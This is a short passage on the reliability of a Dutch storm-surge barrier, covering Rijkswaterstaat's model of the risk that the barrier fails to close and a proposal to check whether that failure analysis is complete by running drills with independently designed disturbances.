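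Calculation can't fully replace experience here. Rijkswaterstaat uses a model to estimate the risk that its barrier won't close, and tests and replaces parts accordingly. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes concerns that this kind of analysis leaves out relevant failures.

Drills test the analysis faster, though only partially. Before each drill, the analysts could list every way they expect the barrier to fail, and people who haven't seen the list could design the disturbances. If the drills keep producing failures that aren't on the list, the analysis is missing too much to rely on.
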